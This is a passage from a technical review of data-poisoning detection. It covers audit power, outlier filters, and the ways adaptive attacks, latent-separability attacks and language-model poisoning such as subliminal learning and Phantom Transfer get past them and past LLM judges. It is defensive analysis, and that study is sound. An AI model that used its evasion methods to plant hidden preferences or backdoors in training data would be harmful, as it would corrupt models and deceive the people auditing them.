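Using clean fine-tuned models as an additional reference raised the result to all 108. However, in each of three matched pairs of a poisoned and a clean model trained on the same task, the comparison of attention outputs (activations from one part of the network) ranked that task first for both models. The change in activations showed what the model had trained on, but not whether the data was poisoned.

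They also tested a published trigger-reconstruction method on 18 of the poisoned models, and it flagged none of them. This is unsurprising, because those models had no trigger to reconstruct. The method flagged two of four other models that had a trigger.

### How large an audit has to be

Passing an audit that misses many attacks is only weak evidence that a model is clean. Suppose one model in ten is poisoned and an audit has 54% power and a 3.3% false positive rate, as in the experiments above. About one in twenty of the models that pass will be poisoned.

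Shihab and colleagues show how to calculate an audit's power in advance. They study benchmark leakage, where an unknown share α of the test questions was in the training data. A model's behaviour on a question follows P0 if the question is new and P1 if it was in the training data. This gives the same mixture as for poisoning, with α in place of the poison fraction.

The auditor needs a score f, such as how surprising the model finds the text of a question, and some examples of both seen and unseen questions. From these, the auditor estimates the score's efficacy,

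e = |mean of f on seen questions − mean of f on unseen questions| / standard deviation of f on unseen questions.

This is the shift δ from the earlier examples. For a false positive rate of 5% and a power of 80%, the audit needs about

m = (2.486/(αe))²

questions. The constant is the sum of 1.645, the cut for a 5% false positive rate, and 0.841, the margin for 80% power. Halving the share to be detected quadruples the number of questions. With a dataset of fixed size, the same formula gives the smallest detectable share, 2.486/(e√m). If the clean mean comes from a reference of n₀ records, then 1/(1/m + 1/n₀) replaces m.

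Applied to 50,000 training records, with the mean score as the test, the formula gives these poison fractions:

| Shift δ of poisoned records | Smallest detectable fraction if the clean mean is known exactly | Smallest detectable fraction with 5,000 clean reference records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 4.4% | 14.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 1.8% |

In the earlier example, 2,500 pictures (5% of the dataset) were weakly poisoned, with a shift of 0.5. That percentage is below the 7.4% in the table for 5,000 reference pictures, so the absence of an alarm would be poor evidence that the dataset is clean.

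A different score might do better, but only up to a limit. Shihab and colleagues define a quantity ρ, where ρ² is the average of (p₁/p₀ − 1)² over unseen questions and p₁/p₀ is the ratio of an outcome's probabilities under P1 and P0. No score based on the same observations can have an efficacy above ρ. For any test at all, the false positive rate and the probability of missing the leak add up to at least

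1 − ½√((1 + α²ρ²)ᵐ − 1).

With α at 1%, ρ at 1 and 1,000 questions, a test with a 5% false positive rate can't have more than about 21% power. To exceed that limit, an auditor needs more questions or a more revealing way to probe the model, because a better statistical test won't help.

The formula for m overestimated power when Shihab and colleagues tried it on nine combinations of language model and text source in which the seen and unseen texts were properly matched. The sample sizes it gave should have produced 80% power, but actual power was between 1% and 74%. Shihab and colleagues didn't isolate the cause, but they suspect the normal approximation behind the formula, because their estimates of efficacy had mostly held up on new data. The approximation is unreliable for small samples, and in one set of trials the formula had called for only 8 to 42 texts.

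Simulation worked better than the formula. They built artificial audits from the calibration scores, with a known share of seen texts, and ran the exact permutation test they planned to use. They then increased the sample until the share of audits that raised an alarm reached the target. The resulting sample sizes gave between 78.5% and 92% power in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, the simulation never reached the target, so it produced no sample size. The formula had given a sample size of 22 texts for that combination, at which the actual power was 1%.

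A defender can run the same kind of simulation by planting known attacks in clean data, which estimates the test's power against those attacks. For an unknown attack, δ is also unknown, so the defender can only state which combinations of shift and poison fraction the test would probably have caught.

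## Finding poisoned records by searching for outliers

When a global test raises an alarm, the defender will usually want to know which records to remove. Most methods for finding them score every record by how unusual it is and remove the highest-scoring ones. These methods all assume that poisoned records lie apart from clean ones in some measurable space, such as pixels, word counts, a model's representations, or the model's error on each record throughout training.

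In the earlier notation, these methods look for a score with a large δ. If the score is good enough, every poisoned record stands out, as the 250 blatant records among ten million did. But the attacker has some control over where the poisoned records lie, and a score can fail even when they are far from the clean ones.

### Distance filters

The simplest filters measure distance directly. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested these five:

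| Filter | Score for each record |
| --- | --- |
| Class centre | Distance from the average of all records with the same label |
| Slab | Distance from that average, measured only along the line that joins the two class averages |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest record |
| Subspace | Distance from the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data |
| Loss | Error on the record of a model trained on the whole dataset |

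In their experiments, the defender removes the highest-scoring 5% of each class and trains on the rest. A filter with a fixed quota like this can't detect poisoning, because it removes just as many records from a clean dataset.

Distances between raw pictures, like Gaussian kernels on pixels, are a poor guide to which pictures are poisoned. Zeng and colleagues ranked the pictures in each CIFAR-10 class by their distance from the class average and presumed the nearest 100 were clean. When the poisoned pictures had an added patch and a changed label, 63 of the 100 pictures kept from the target class were clean, compared with about 67 if they had been chosen at random. Most later methods therefore measure distances between the model's representations of the pictures, where a trigger that the model has learned to use can make a large difference.

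### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Madry introduced spectral signatures in 2018. The method works on one class at a time:

1. Train a model on the suspect data and compute a representation for every record in the class.
2. Subtract the average representation of the class from each one.
3. Find the top singular vector, which is the direction along which the centred representations vary most.
4. Project each centred representation onto this direction and square the result. This is the record's score.
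5. Remove the records with the highest scores.

Searching for outliers can work because, when only a small fraction of a class is poisoned, the average of the class's representations lies much closer to the centre of the clean ones than to the centre of the poisoned ones. If the fraction is f and the centres are d standard deviations apart, the average is fd standard deviations from the clean centre and (1 − f)d from the poisoned one.

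In the road-sign example, 500 of the 5,000 speed-limit pictures have a yellow square, so f is 0.1. If d is 4, the clean centre is 0.4 from the average and the poisoned centre is 3.6 from it. With ordinary variation of one standard deviation included, the average score is about 1.2 for a clean picture and about 14 for a patched one.

This calculation assumes that the top singular vector points from the clean centre to the poisoned one. Poison raises the variance in that direction from 1 to 1 + f(1 − f)d², or 2.44 here. If lighting causes a variance of 2 in another direction, the method still picks the right direction. With only 50 patched pictures, the variance in the poisoned direction would be 1.16, and the method would rank the pictures by their lighting.

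The user also has to choose how many records to remove. Every class has a direction of greatest variation and some records with the highest scores, so the ranking doesn't show whether a class contains any poison.

### Activation clustering

In activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues proposed the same year, the defender looks for two groups instead of a direction. The defender reduces the representations of a class to a few dimensions and splits them into two groups with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each record to the nearer of two centres and then recomputes the centres. The defender then suspects the smaller group.

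K-means returns two groups even for a clean class, so the defender needs a rule for deciding when a split is suspicious. One simple rule is to flag the smaller group only if it makes up less than a chosen fraction of the class.

Tang and colleagues' comparison showed that activation clustering is weak against triggers that work only on one source class. A more recent experiment shows that it can also fail against the simplest kind of backdoor.

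### Too much poison to look unusual

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) combined the two methods and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of 4,708 small chest X-rays labelled normal or pneumonia. The attack put a 3-by-3-pixel white square in the corner of some pictures and changed their labels to the target class. Tamang trained five models at each poison fraction. The smaller group in a class was flagged if it made up at most 35% of that class.

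The table gives averages over the five models. The AUC measures how well the spectral score ranks poisoned pictures above clean ones, and the last column gives the share of poisoned pictures that clustering flagged.

| Dataset | Poison fraction | Poisoned share of target class | Attack success | Spectral AUC | Found by clustering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 1% | 4% | 98.9% | 0.986 | 99.6% |
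| PneumoniaMNIST | 5% | 16% | 99.9% | 0.940 | 99.8% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 10% | 28% | 100% | 0.894 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0% |

With 10% of the X-rays poisoned, clustering found 466 to 471 of the 471 poisoned pictures and flagged no clean ones. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it flagged none of the 50,000 pictures with any of the five models, although the backdoor worked almost every time.

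The 35% rule probably explains the zero. The attack moved 5,000 pictures into a class that already had 5,000, so each group made up half of the class. Tamang treats this explanation as likely but unconfirmed, because the experiment didn't record how k-means had divided the class. If k-means did separate the poisoned pictures from the clean ones, the rule stops working once the poison fraction on CIFAR-10 passes about 5.4%, just above the 5% at which clustering still found nearly all the poisoned pictures.

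Tamang does not explain why the spectral score collapses, but the collapse follows from the geometry above. When f is ½, the class average lies halfway between the two centres, so both are at distance d/2 from it. They differ only in which side of the average they are on, and squaring the projections removes that difference. The score therefore no longer separates the poisoned pictures from the clean ones, even if they are as far apart as ever.

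The milder decline in the other rows has a different cause. Tamang replaced each spectral score with its rank within its own class, so the top pictures of a clean class score as high as those of the poisoned class. Even if every poisoned X-ray outranked every clean one in the target class, the AUC could be at most 0.986, 0.941 and 0.900 at the three poison fractions. The actual values are almost the same, so the spectral score separated poisoned from clean X-rays nearly perfectly within that class. On CIFAR-10 at 10%, the actual AUC of 0.545 is far below the limit of 0.778.

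Combining the methods could not help there, because the combined score averages the spectral rank and the clustering flag, and the flag was always zero. Requiring both methods to agree can also discard correct detections. In one run on the X-rays, clustering alone found all 235 poisoned pictures without a false positive. The two methods agreed on only 145, because the agreement rule accepts only the top tenth of each class by spectral score, and the class had 1,449 pictures.

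### Counting the labels

The record filter flagged nothing in the poisoned CIFAR-10 dataset, but a defender could have detected the attack with a one-line count of the labels. The clean dataset has exactly 5,000 pictures in each class. After the attack, the target class had 10,000 and the other nine had about 4,444 each.

Counting the pictures in the target class would also have detected the weaker attacks. If the classes weren't exactly equal and each picture had an independent one-in-ten chance of belonging to the target class, the number of target pictures would have a standard deviation of about 67 across clean datasets. Poisoning 1% of the pictures adds 500 to the class, or about 7.5 standard deviations.

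Counting narrows the poison down to one class, but half of the 10,000 pictures are clean, so the defender still can't tell which ones are poisoned. Counting also works only if the defender knows how many pictures each class should have. One hospital may see twice as many pneumonia cases as another, so an unusual proportion of normal X-rays could have nothing to do with poisoning. Clean-label poison doesn't change the counts, and an attacker who replaces records can keep them constant, as in the road-sign example.

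Clustering was also unreliable on clean data. Tamang's five models differed only in their random starting point, but on clean CIFAR-10, clustering flagged 1,731 pictures with one model, 1,499 with another and none with the other three. A defender who treated any flag as a sign of poisoning would have raised a false alarm with two of the five models.

### Robust covariance

Natural variation that is larger than the effect of the poison calls for a different remedy. SPECTRE, which Hayase and colleagues published in 2021, rescales the representations so that ordinary variation is the same in every direction. In *SAGE*'s summary, it has three steps:

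1. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean representations in a class, using methods that a minority of outliers can't distort much.
2. Use the estimate to whiten the data, which means stretching or shrinking each direction until clean records have a variance of 1 in all of them.
3. Rank the records by how far they deviate along the directions that still have unusually high variance, and remove the top ones.

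Suppose lighting causes a variance of 100 in one direction, while the yellow squares raise the variance in another from 1 to 2.44. Spectral signatures would pick the lighting direction, because its variance is larger. Whitening reduces the variance due to lighting to 1 and leaves the other at 2.44, which is now the larger of the two.

The estimate has to be robust because the defender can't tell which records are clean. An ordinary covariance computed from the whole class would include the extra variance from the poison, so whitening would shrink 2.44 to 1 as well. Robust estimation needs a clear majority of clean records, so SPECTRE probably wouldn't work when half the class is poisoned.

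### Attackers who know the filter

Unlike the attackers described so far, those studied by Koh and colleagues try to avoid the filters. Their attacker wants a classifier to make as many mistakes as possible and adds poisoned records equal to 3% of the clean training set. The five filters defeated every existing attack that Koh and colleagues tried. They then designed three new attacks to get past the filters.

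Adding about 124 poisoned emails, or 3%, to a spam filter's training set of 4,137 raised its error rate from 3% to 24%, even though the defender removed 5% of each class before training. The same share of poison raised a film-review classifier's error rate from 12% to 29%. The researchers designed the poison to evade all five outlier filters but tested the filters one at a time. These figures are for the filter that limited the damage most.

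The attacks kept every poisoned record within the filters' limits and placed many of these records close together. For the class-centre filter, for example, a poisoned email can be as far from the average as the most unusual emails that the defender keeps. Grouping helps against the nearest-neighbours filter, which accepts an email with five near-copies because it isn't isolated. Tight groups also affect the other filters' estimates of what is normal. When a model is trained on the whole dataset, fitting 60 similar emails reduces the total loss more than fitting one, and once the model fits them, the loss on each is low.

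The poisoned emails can look acceptable and still do so much damage because they all pull the classifier in the same direction, so their weak effects add up. Clean emails near the edge of the normal range pull it in many different directions, and most of their effects cancel out.

Poison of this kind only has to lie in the region the filter accepts, even if it isn't close to the clean records. A stricter filter shrinks that region but also removes unusual clean records, and the region can't shrink to nothing unless the filter removes the whole dataset.

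The coordination could reveal the attack. Koh and colleagues prove that, for two common kinds of linear classifier and filters of suitable shape, an attacker can put all the poison at two points, one in each class, without weakening the attack. A defender might notice these points by searching for unusually dense groups instead of isolated records. But ordinary email also contains many near-copies, such as newsletters, so the defender would still need to inspect any dense group.

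These results are for linear models, and the attacker knew the clean training data, the test emails and the training procedure. When the attacker didn't have the test emails, the two stronger attacks raised the spam filter's error to between 16.5% and 19%. The loss filter became much more effective when the defender trained the model in a way the attacker hadn't expected. The attacks were also weaker on two image datasets for which earlier work had proved limits on the possible damage.

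### Latent separability

A backdoor works because the neural network treats triggered pictures differently, so their representations should differ too, which would make the attacker's task harder. Researchers call this assumption latent separability, and spectral signatures, activation clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE all rely on it.

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2022), Qi and colleagues designed backdoors to break the assumption. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach. The attacker adds cover records as well as poisoned ones. Cover records contain the trigger but keep their correct labels, so the trigger alone no longer predicts the target class. The poisoned representations therefore blend in with the clean ones, as they do with source-specific triggers. The attack has evaded all four of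 these methods.

This makes the attack less reliable. When Gao, Peng and colleagues reproduced it on CIFAR-10, with 0.3% of the records poisoned and another 0.3% as cover, it succeeded 73.8% of the time, compared with 99.4% for an ordinary patch on 1% of the records.

Poisoned records can even look more typical of their class than clean ones. Narcissus is a clean-label attack whose trigger is a faint pattern optimised to make a picture look strongly like the target class to a model. Zeng and colleagues used a model trained on data containing this poison to reconstruct a typical picture of each CIFAR-10 class, then kept the 100 pictures nearest to it. All 100 from the target class were poisoned, whereas a random 100 would have included about 10. Searching for outliers by this measure would have removed the clean pictures first.

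### Loss over time

Gao, Peng and colleagues propose Telltale, which uses the model's loss rather than its representations. It measures the loss on every record after each epoch, or pass through the training data, and treats each record's sequence of losses as a signal. They reason that the model is learning two tasks, the real one and the backdoor, and that its errors on them fluctuate differently.

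1. Discard the epochs before the model's loss on validation data has levelled off. The curves differ more clearly after that point.
2. Compress each remaining sequence with a neural network to reduce noise.
3. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes the sequence as a sum of waves of different frequencies.
4. Cluster the results with DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups records in dense regions and doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance. A clean dataset should produce one group.

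The Fourier transform and the compression are both essential. With an ordinary patch on CIFAR-10, the full method found 99.9% of poisoned records and flagged 0.17% of clean ones. Without the transform, it found 83.3% and flagged 40.1% of clean ones. With k-means instead of DBSCAN, the method found about as many poisoned records but flagged 51% of the records in a clean dataset.

Telltale also worked on sound, text and a model that estimates age from photographs, which has no classes to examine separately. Against the attack designed to break latent separability, it found 95.3% of poisoned records with a false positive rate of 1.97%. However, the experiments don't include an attacker who knows about Telltale, who would try to make the losses look normal.

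According to its published summary, Telltale found at least 95.52% of poisoned records and flagged at most 0.61% of clean ones in every evaluation. But in the detailed results, it found 94.65% of poisoned records in one set of recordings, and it flagged 1.97% of clean records when tested against the adaptive attack and 1.24% of records in a clean dataset.

These are strong results, but the low poison fractions affect what they mean in practice. The number of flags in three of the CIFAR-10 experiments can be worked out from the reported rates:

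| Dataset | Poisoned records | Poisoned records flagged | Clean records flagged | Total flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0 | 0 | 620 | 620 |
| Patch, 1% poison | 500 | 500 | 84 | 584 |
| Narcissus, 0.05% poison | 25 | 24 | 305 | 329 |

Telltale found almost all the Narcissus poison, but more than 90% of the records it flagged were clean. These false positives matter little to a defender who only intends to delete the flagged records.

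The total number of flags would mislead a defender who wanted to know whether a dataset was poisoned, because the clean dataset produced the most. One clean dataset is too few to estimate a false alarm rate, but it shows that a method that is good at identifying poisoned records can be poor at detecting whether a dataset is poisoned if the defender just counts its flags.

Two rival methods from 2023 flagged even more of the clean dataset. ASSET flagged 37% and confusion training (CT) flagged 6.6%. Both assume the defender already has some clean records, which Telltale doesn't need.

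### Learning from a few verified records

*SAGE* gives the defender a few examples of the poison. In the main experiments on CIFAR-10, the defender has 22 verified pictures from the suspect dataset, of which 20 are clean (two from each of the ten classes) and two are poisoned.

Twenty-two examples are far too few to train a classifier. The method therefore computes representations with a network trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, which the attacker hasn't touched. It compares every suspect picture with the 22 verified ones and gives it the score

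ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ · simᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ · simᵢⱼ),

where simᵢⱼ is the cosine of the angle between the representations of pictures i and j, and gⱼ is 1 if the verified picture j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The constant τ controls how much more weight the most similar examples get. The score is therefore the weighted share of similar examples that are poisoned, and the defender removes any picture with a score of at least 0.5.

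This method flags pictures for resembling the verified poison rather than for being unusual. But it still needs poisoned records to lie together in the chosen space, away from most clean ones.

Against three clean-label attacks designed to make the model misclassify one particular picture, the method found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned pictures in every setting. It removed between 769 and 995 pictures, so between a third and a half of them were clean. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials. EPIC, a method that uses no verified examples, removed about 20,000 pictures in some of the same experiments but caught fewer than 60 of the 500 poisoned ones. Removing that many at random would have caught about 200.

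On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of 100,000 pictures, the method found only 126 of 250 poisoned pictures, yet the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10% after they were removed. Some attacks fail when half of the poisoned records are removed, so a defender can benefit from an incomplete list of them.

The results for clean-label backdoors were more mixed. The poison made up 1% of CIFAR-10, and the table shows the percentage of attempts in which each backdoor still worked after cleaning. In the last three attacks, the attacker selected the pictures that would make the most effective poison.

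| Attack | No cleaning | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SAGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narcissus | 91.2 | 4.3 | 12.4 | 13.1 |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 27.2 |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8 | 93.8 | 56.1 | 46.2 |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7 | 93.8 | 76.1 | 34.0 |

Activation clustering, the oldest method in the table, did best against Narcissus and made almost no difference to the other three attacks. A defender who tested it only on Narcissus would have greatly overestimated how well it works. SAGE was more consistent, but it still left a backdoor that worked 46% of the time, which is a serious problem.

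The experiments didn't include an attacker who tries to evade SAGE. Such an attacker could make the poisoned records differ from one another, so that two examples no longer represent the rest. *SAGE* acknowledges that this would challenge its main premise, though each poisoned record might then be less effective.

The choice of clean examples also matters. The method removed about 200 clean pictures when the defender took two examples from each class, but about 1,500 to 2,200 when the defender chose them at random. Random selection can leave a class without an example, and the clean pictures in that class then have no known clean picture to resemble.

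A defender who has even one verified poisoned record already knows that the dataset is poisoned, so SAGE, which needs two, is useful only after detection. Those two records could come from an investigation into a model that misbehaved, but people are unlikely to find them by looking through the pictures.

### Human inspection

Zeng and colleagues measured how well people identify poisoned pictures. They made 16 datasets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures each and poisoned 10% of each dataset with a different attack. They recruited 48 professional annotators from three data-labelling companies and assigned three annotators to each dataset. The annotators had to decide whether each picture was clean and matched its label.

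| What the attacker changed | Number of attacks | Poisoned pictures missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label only | 1 | 8.3% |
| Label and picture | 10 | 10.8% |
| Picture only | 5 | More than 86% |

The annotators also flagged 9.1% of clean pictures. When only the picture had changed, they flagged less than 14% of poisoned pictures, which is not much higher. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so people might do better with larger ones.

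At these rates, finding two poisoned examples for SAGE would be slow. If 1% of a dataset is clean-label poison and annotators recognise 14% of the poisoned pictures, they would have to look at about 1,400 pictures to find two. They would also flag about 130 clean pictures, and the defender would need some other way to tell which two flags were correct.

### Choosing a clean reference from suspect data

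Inspection is no better at producing a clean reference. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, a random sample of 100 pictures has a 63% chance of including at least one poisoned picture. After annotators with these error rates discard every picture they flag, the chance is still about 61% for clean-label poison.

A single poisoned picture in a reference set of 100 was enough to make one detector fail. Other defences failed with only slightly more contamination. Zeng and colleagues tested a meta-classifier with a reference set of 1,000 pictures, and its AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.628 when ten of them were poisoned. SCAn is an exception, as it tolerated far more poison in its reference set.

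META-SIFT is a method for selecting a clean reference set from the suspect dataset. A model trained only on clean records should make large errors on poisoned ones, because it hasn't learned the altered labels or the trigger. The method therefore searches for the two-way split of the dataset that gives a model trained on one part the highest possible loss on the other. Trying every split would be impossible, so it gives each record a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually during training. It repeats this with several models and keeps the records with the highest average weights.

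Selecting a small clean subset is easier than identifying all the poison. A defence may need only 1,000 clean pictures out of 50,000, so the method can leave out every doubtful record, including thousands of clean ones. Zeng and colleagues report that the selected subset contained no poisoned records under a wide range of attacks.

A ranking can reliably identify clean records and still be poor at identifying poisoned ones. The experiments in *SAGE* used META-SIFT in reverse, removing the 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures it ranked least likely to be clean. On average, those 1,000 included at most 105 of the 500 poisoned pictures, and in some settings as few as 24.

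## Language-model training data in which every record looks ordinary

All these methods need poisoned records to be unusual in some way, such as having a pixel patch, a wrong label or an odd loss curve. But in some poisoned language-model data, every record is an ordinary question with a sensible answer, and the poison is a slight bias across thousands of them. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that checking fine-tuning samples one at a time can't rule out harm, because individually harmless samples can carry harmful information together.

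### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up a trait from text that never mentions the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and ask it to continue number sequences such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a student model on the teacher's numbers. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

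Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also showed it in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. A person reading the numbers could not tell which teacher model had the preference for cats.

One explanation is that the teacher and the student start from the same base model, in which certain numbers are linked to certain animals. Draganov and colleagues point out that the effect almost disappeared when Qwen learned from data written by GPT-4o, which fits this explanation. If it is right, a human reviewer, or a model built on a different base model, would find little trace of the signal in the numbers.

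### Phantom Transfer

Phantom Transfer, the attack behind the pro-British answers described earlier, adapts subliminal learning to everyday questions and answers. The hidden preference passes even between unrelated models, such as from Google's Gemma 3 to GPT-4.1, so the transfer can't depend entirely on the models having the same initial weights.

Draganov and colleagues tried four targets (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom) on four student models. They asked each student roughly 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favorite religion" and counted how often it named the target. The 16 students trained on answers from Gemma 3 named the target 51% of the time on average, compared with less than 1% for students trained on clean answers.

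(The paper gives 51% as the average for 32 students, half of which learned from answers by GPT-4.1. The figures in its own tables average 44% over all 32.)

The strength of the effect varied from 2% for Stalin in one student to 92% for Reagan in another. In a separate experiment with 30 public figures as targets, the largest student named Nelson Mandela 48 percentage points more often after training. The same procedure had no effect for Picasso, Orwell and several others.

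### Eleven defences

Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences that act on the data before training, including a control that removes 10% of the records at random. The main filters have a basic version, for a defender who suspects poisoning but doesn't know the attack, and an oracle version, for a defender who knows exactly how the attack works and what its target is.

- **Word frequency** flags records that contain words unusually common in the suspect dataset compared with a reference dataset. The oracle version uses a clean version of the poisoned dataset as its reference.
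- **The LLM judge** is a language model that reviews every record. In the basic version, it first reads up to 1,000 records and lists suspicious themes to look for. In the oracle version, it gets a full description of the attack instead.
- **Paraphrasing** removes nothing. Another language model rewrites every answer.

The table shows how many poisoned records each defence removed, as a range over the four targets, and how often the students named the target afterwards, averaged over 16 students.

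| Defence | Poisoned records removed | Target named after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 51% |
| Random removal | 10% | 56% |
| Word frequency, basic | 4.1–5.1% | 52% |
| Word frequency, oracle | 4.3–5.4% | 53% |
| LLM judge, basic | 0.1–1.2% | 53% |
| LLM judge, oracle | 1.4–5.8% | 48% |
| Paraphrasing | 0% | 36% |

Every filter caught less of the poison than random removal did. The students named the target slightly more often after random removal than after no defence, so differences of about five points between rows are probably noise.

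The basic versions of the filters caught every poisoned record in an older attack that used a conspicuous trigger word, so the filters themselves work. But the Phantom Transfer data contained little that they could detect. The word-frequency filter mostly flagged computer code because of its formatting. The basic judge flagged records that seemed unsafe, such as a randomly generated password and an invented headline about an actor's death, neither of which is connected to the target.

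From the pro-British data, the oracle judge removed an answer that gave tea and rain as examples of liquids, one that spelled "optimisation" with an s, and one that wrote the equation of a line as y = mx + c instead of y = mx + b, the usual form in American textbooks. These may well be traces of the hidden preference, but many people with no special love of Britain write such things, so each record is very weak evidence. The judge's removals made little difference to the students, which suggests that the rest of the data carried the preference too.

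Draganov and colleagues also tested four outlier-detection methods as defences: spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE and isolation forest, which flags records that a few random splits can separate from the rest. They applied these methods to a separate text model's representations of the records. GPT-4.1 mini, trained on the records that remained after filtering, still named the target between 30% and 82% of the time.

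These failures are less informative than they look. Outlier methods search for a poisoned minority that differs from a clean majority, but every record in the main datasets was poisoned. Even a good filter would have had trouble, because any records it kept would still be poisoned.

Draganov and colleagues also mixed 25,000 poisoned answers with 25,000 clean ones to create a backdoor, so that the model showed the preference mainly when a prompt mentioned a particular subject. The backdoor still worked after the oracle judge filtered the data and after paraphrasing. They didn't report how the outlier methods performed on this mixture, which would have been a fairer test of those methods.

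### Paraphrasing

Of the defences tested on all 16 students, only paraphrasing clearly weakened the attack. It reduced the average from 51% to 36%. Draganov and colleagues call this drop of almost a third marginal, and 36% is still far above the rate for clean data.

In one of their examples, the pro-British teacher is prompted for three things that people often forget when planning a party, and it answers "Ice. Bin liners. Extension cords." The paraphrase changes "bin liners" to "trash bags", which removes the British word but keeps the same three items in the same order. If part of the preference lies in what the teacher mentions, rewording the answer won't remove that part.

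Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn during their early training to associate certain wording and framing with particular countries, people or religions. This would explain why the effect passes between unrelated models and survives paraphrasing, and why open-ended prompts transmit the preference better, since a request for a story leaves the teacher more choices than an arithmetic question does. The researchers haven't identified the features responsible, so nobody can yet say what a filter should look for.

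### Comparing flags on clean and poisoned data

A filter that misses 95% of the poison could still reveal that a dataset is poisoned, if it flagged noticeably more records there than in clean data. Draganov and colleagues report how often the two basic filters flagged records in a clean dataset of similar short answers:

| Basic filter | Clean records flagged | Poisoned records flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
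| Word frequency | 3.6% | 4.1–5.1% |
| LLM judge | 7.8% | 0.1–1.2% |

The word-frequency filter flags clean and poisoned records at slightly different rates, but the difference could be statistically significant in a large dataset. With 50,000 records in each set, the filter would flag about 1,800 clean records and 2,050 of those poisoned to favour Catholicism. That difference would be about four standard deviations if records were independent. The evidence is weaker than that because the filter chooses its suspicious words from the dataset it is testing, and one common word can add hundreds of flags.

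The judge, by contrast, flagged at least six times as many clean records as poisoned ones, so a defender who treated a large number of flags as a warning would have suspected the clean dataset. Draganov and colleagues describe the rates on clean and poisoned data as comparable, which is hard to reconcile with 7.8% and 0.1%.

With 50,000 records in each set, the difference in the judge's flag rates would be overwhelming evidence that the two datasets differ, but poison was not the only difference between them. To hide the attack, Draganov and colleagues had removed every poisoned record that matched a long list of words or that a language model classified as suggestive. They describe no such filtering for the clean dataset. Records that had already passed one language-model review would naturally be flagged less often in another. The basic judge also generates a new list of suspicious themes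 for each dataset, so its flag rate depends partly on that list.

The same problem affects word frequency. The removal lists contain many everyday words, including "lovely" and "king" for Britain and "tax" for Reagan, and deleting every answer that contains them also changes the frequencies of other words. To separate the effect of the poison from that of the cleaning, the defender would have to apply the same removal steps to the clean dataset before comparing the two. The defender would therefore need to know how the attacker prepared the data, in addition to having a clean reference.

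### What a weak classifier could show about a whole dataset

For the eleventh defence, Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier on actual records from the attack, an advantage no real defender would have. The five classes were clean answers and poisoned answers for each of the four targets, with 12,000 records in each class. The classifier was right roughly 30% of the time according to the paper's main text, and 40% according to its appendix, compared with 20% for random guessing.

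This classifier is poor at filtering individual records, but it could give strong evidence about a whole dataset. The following calculation illustrates this using the lower figure, and is not a finding of the paper.

On 1,000 test records, random guessing would give about 200 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 12.6. The classifier would give about 300, which is 7.9 standard deviations higher. So the classes clearly differ, even though the classifier gets most individual records wrong.

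A suspect dataset doesn't come with the correct answers, so the defender would count how often the classifier chooses each class. If the errors are spread evenly, each wrong class gets 17.5% of the verdicts. The classifier would label about 175 of 1,000 clean records as pro-British, compared with 300 of 1,000 pro-British records. The difference is about ten standard deviations. A pro-British verdict on a single record is weak evidence. If half the records were clean and half pro-British, it would raise the probability that the record is poisoned from 50% to 63%.

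The count would also detect lower poison fractions in a large enough dataset. The classifier would label about 8,750 of 50,000 clean records pro-British. Poisoning 5% of the records would add about 312, or 3.7 standard deviations.

This calculation assumes that the defender has the right kind of poison to train on, which means they have already guessed both the attack and the target. It also assumes they have a matched clean set to show what share of verdicts is normally pro-British. If a harmless difference in the questions raised that share by one percentage point, 50,000 clean records would produce 500 extra pro-British verdicts, more than the 312 from the poison.

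The classifier's performance also varied between datasets. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate, was 0.60 for the Stalin data and 0.26 for the Catholicism data. Some of its success may come from how the attackers cleaned the data. An answer that mentions London can't belong to the pro-British class, because the removal list for that class includes London. A classifier could therefore beat 20% without detecting any hidden preference.

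Draganov and colleagues used the classifier to discard every record that it didn't label as clean, and then trained GPT-4.1 mini on the rest. The table compares the results with those for random removal:

| Target | After random removal | After the classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catholicism | 66% | 34% |
| Reagan | 78% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 0% |
| UK | 36% | 36% |

The classifier stopped the attack for Stalin, the target whose data it recognised best. For the UK, it left only 4,266 records, but the student model still named the UK as often as it did after random removal.

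### Scoring data by the trait it would produce

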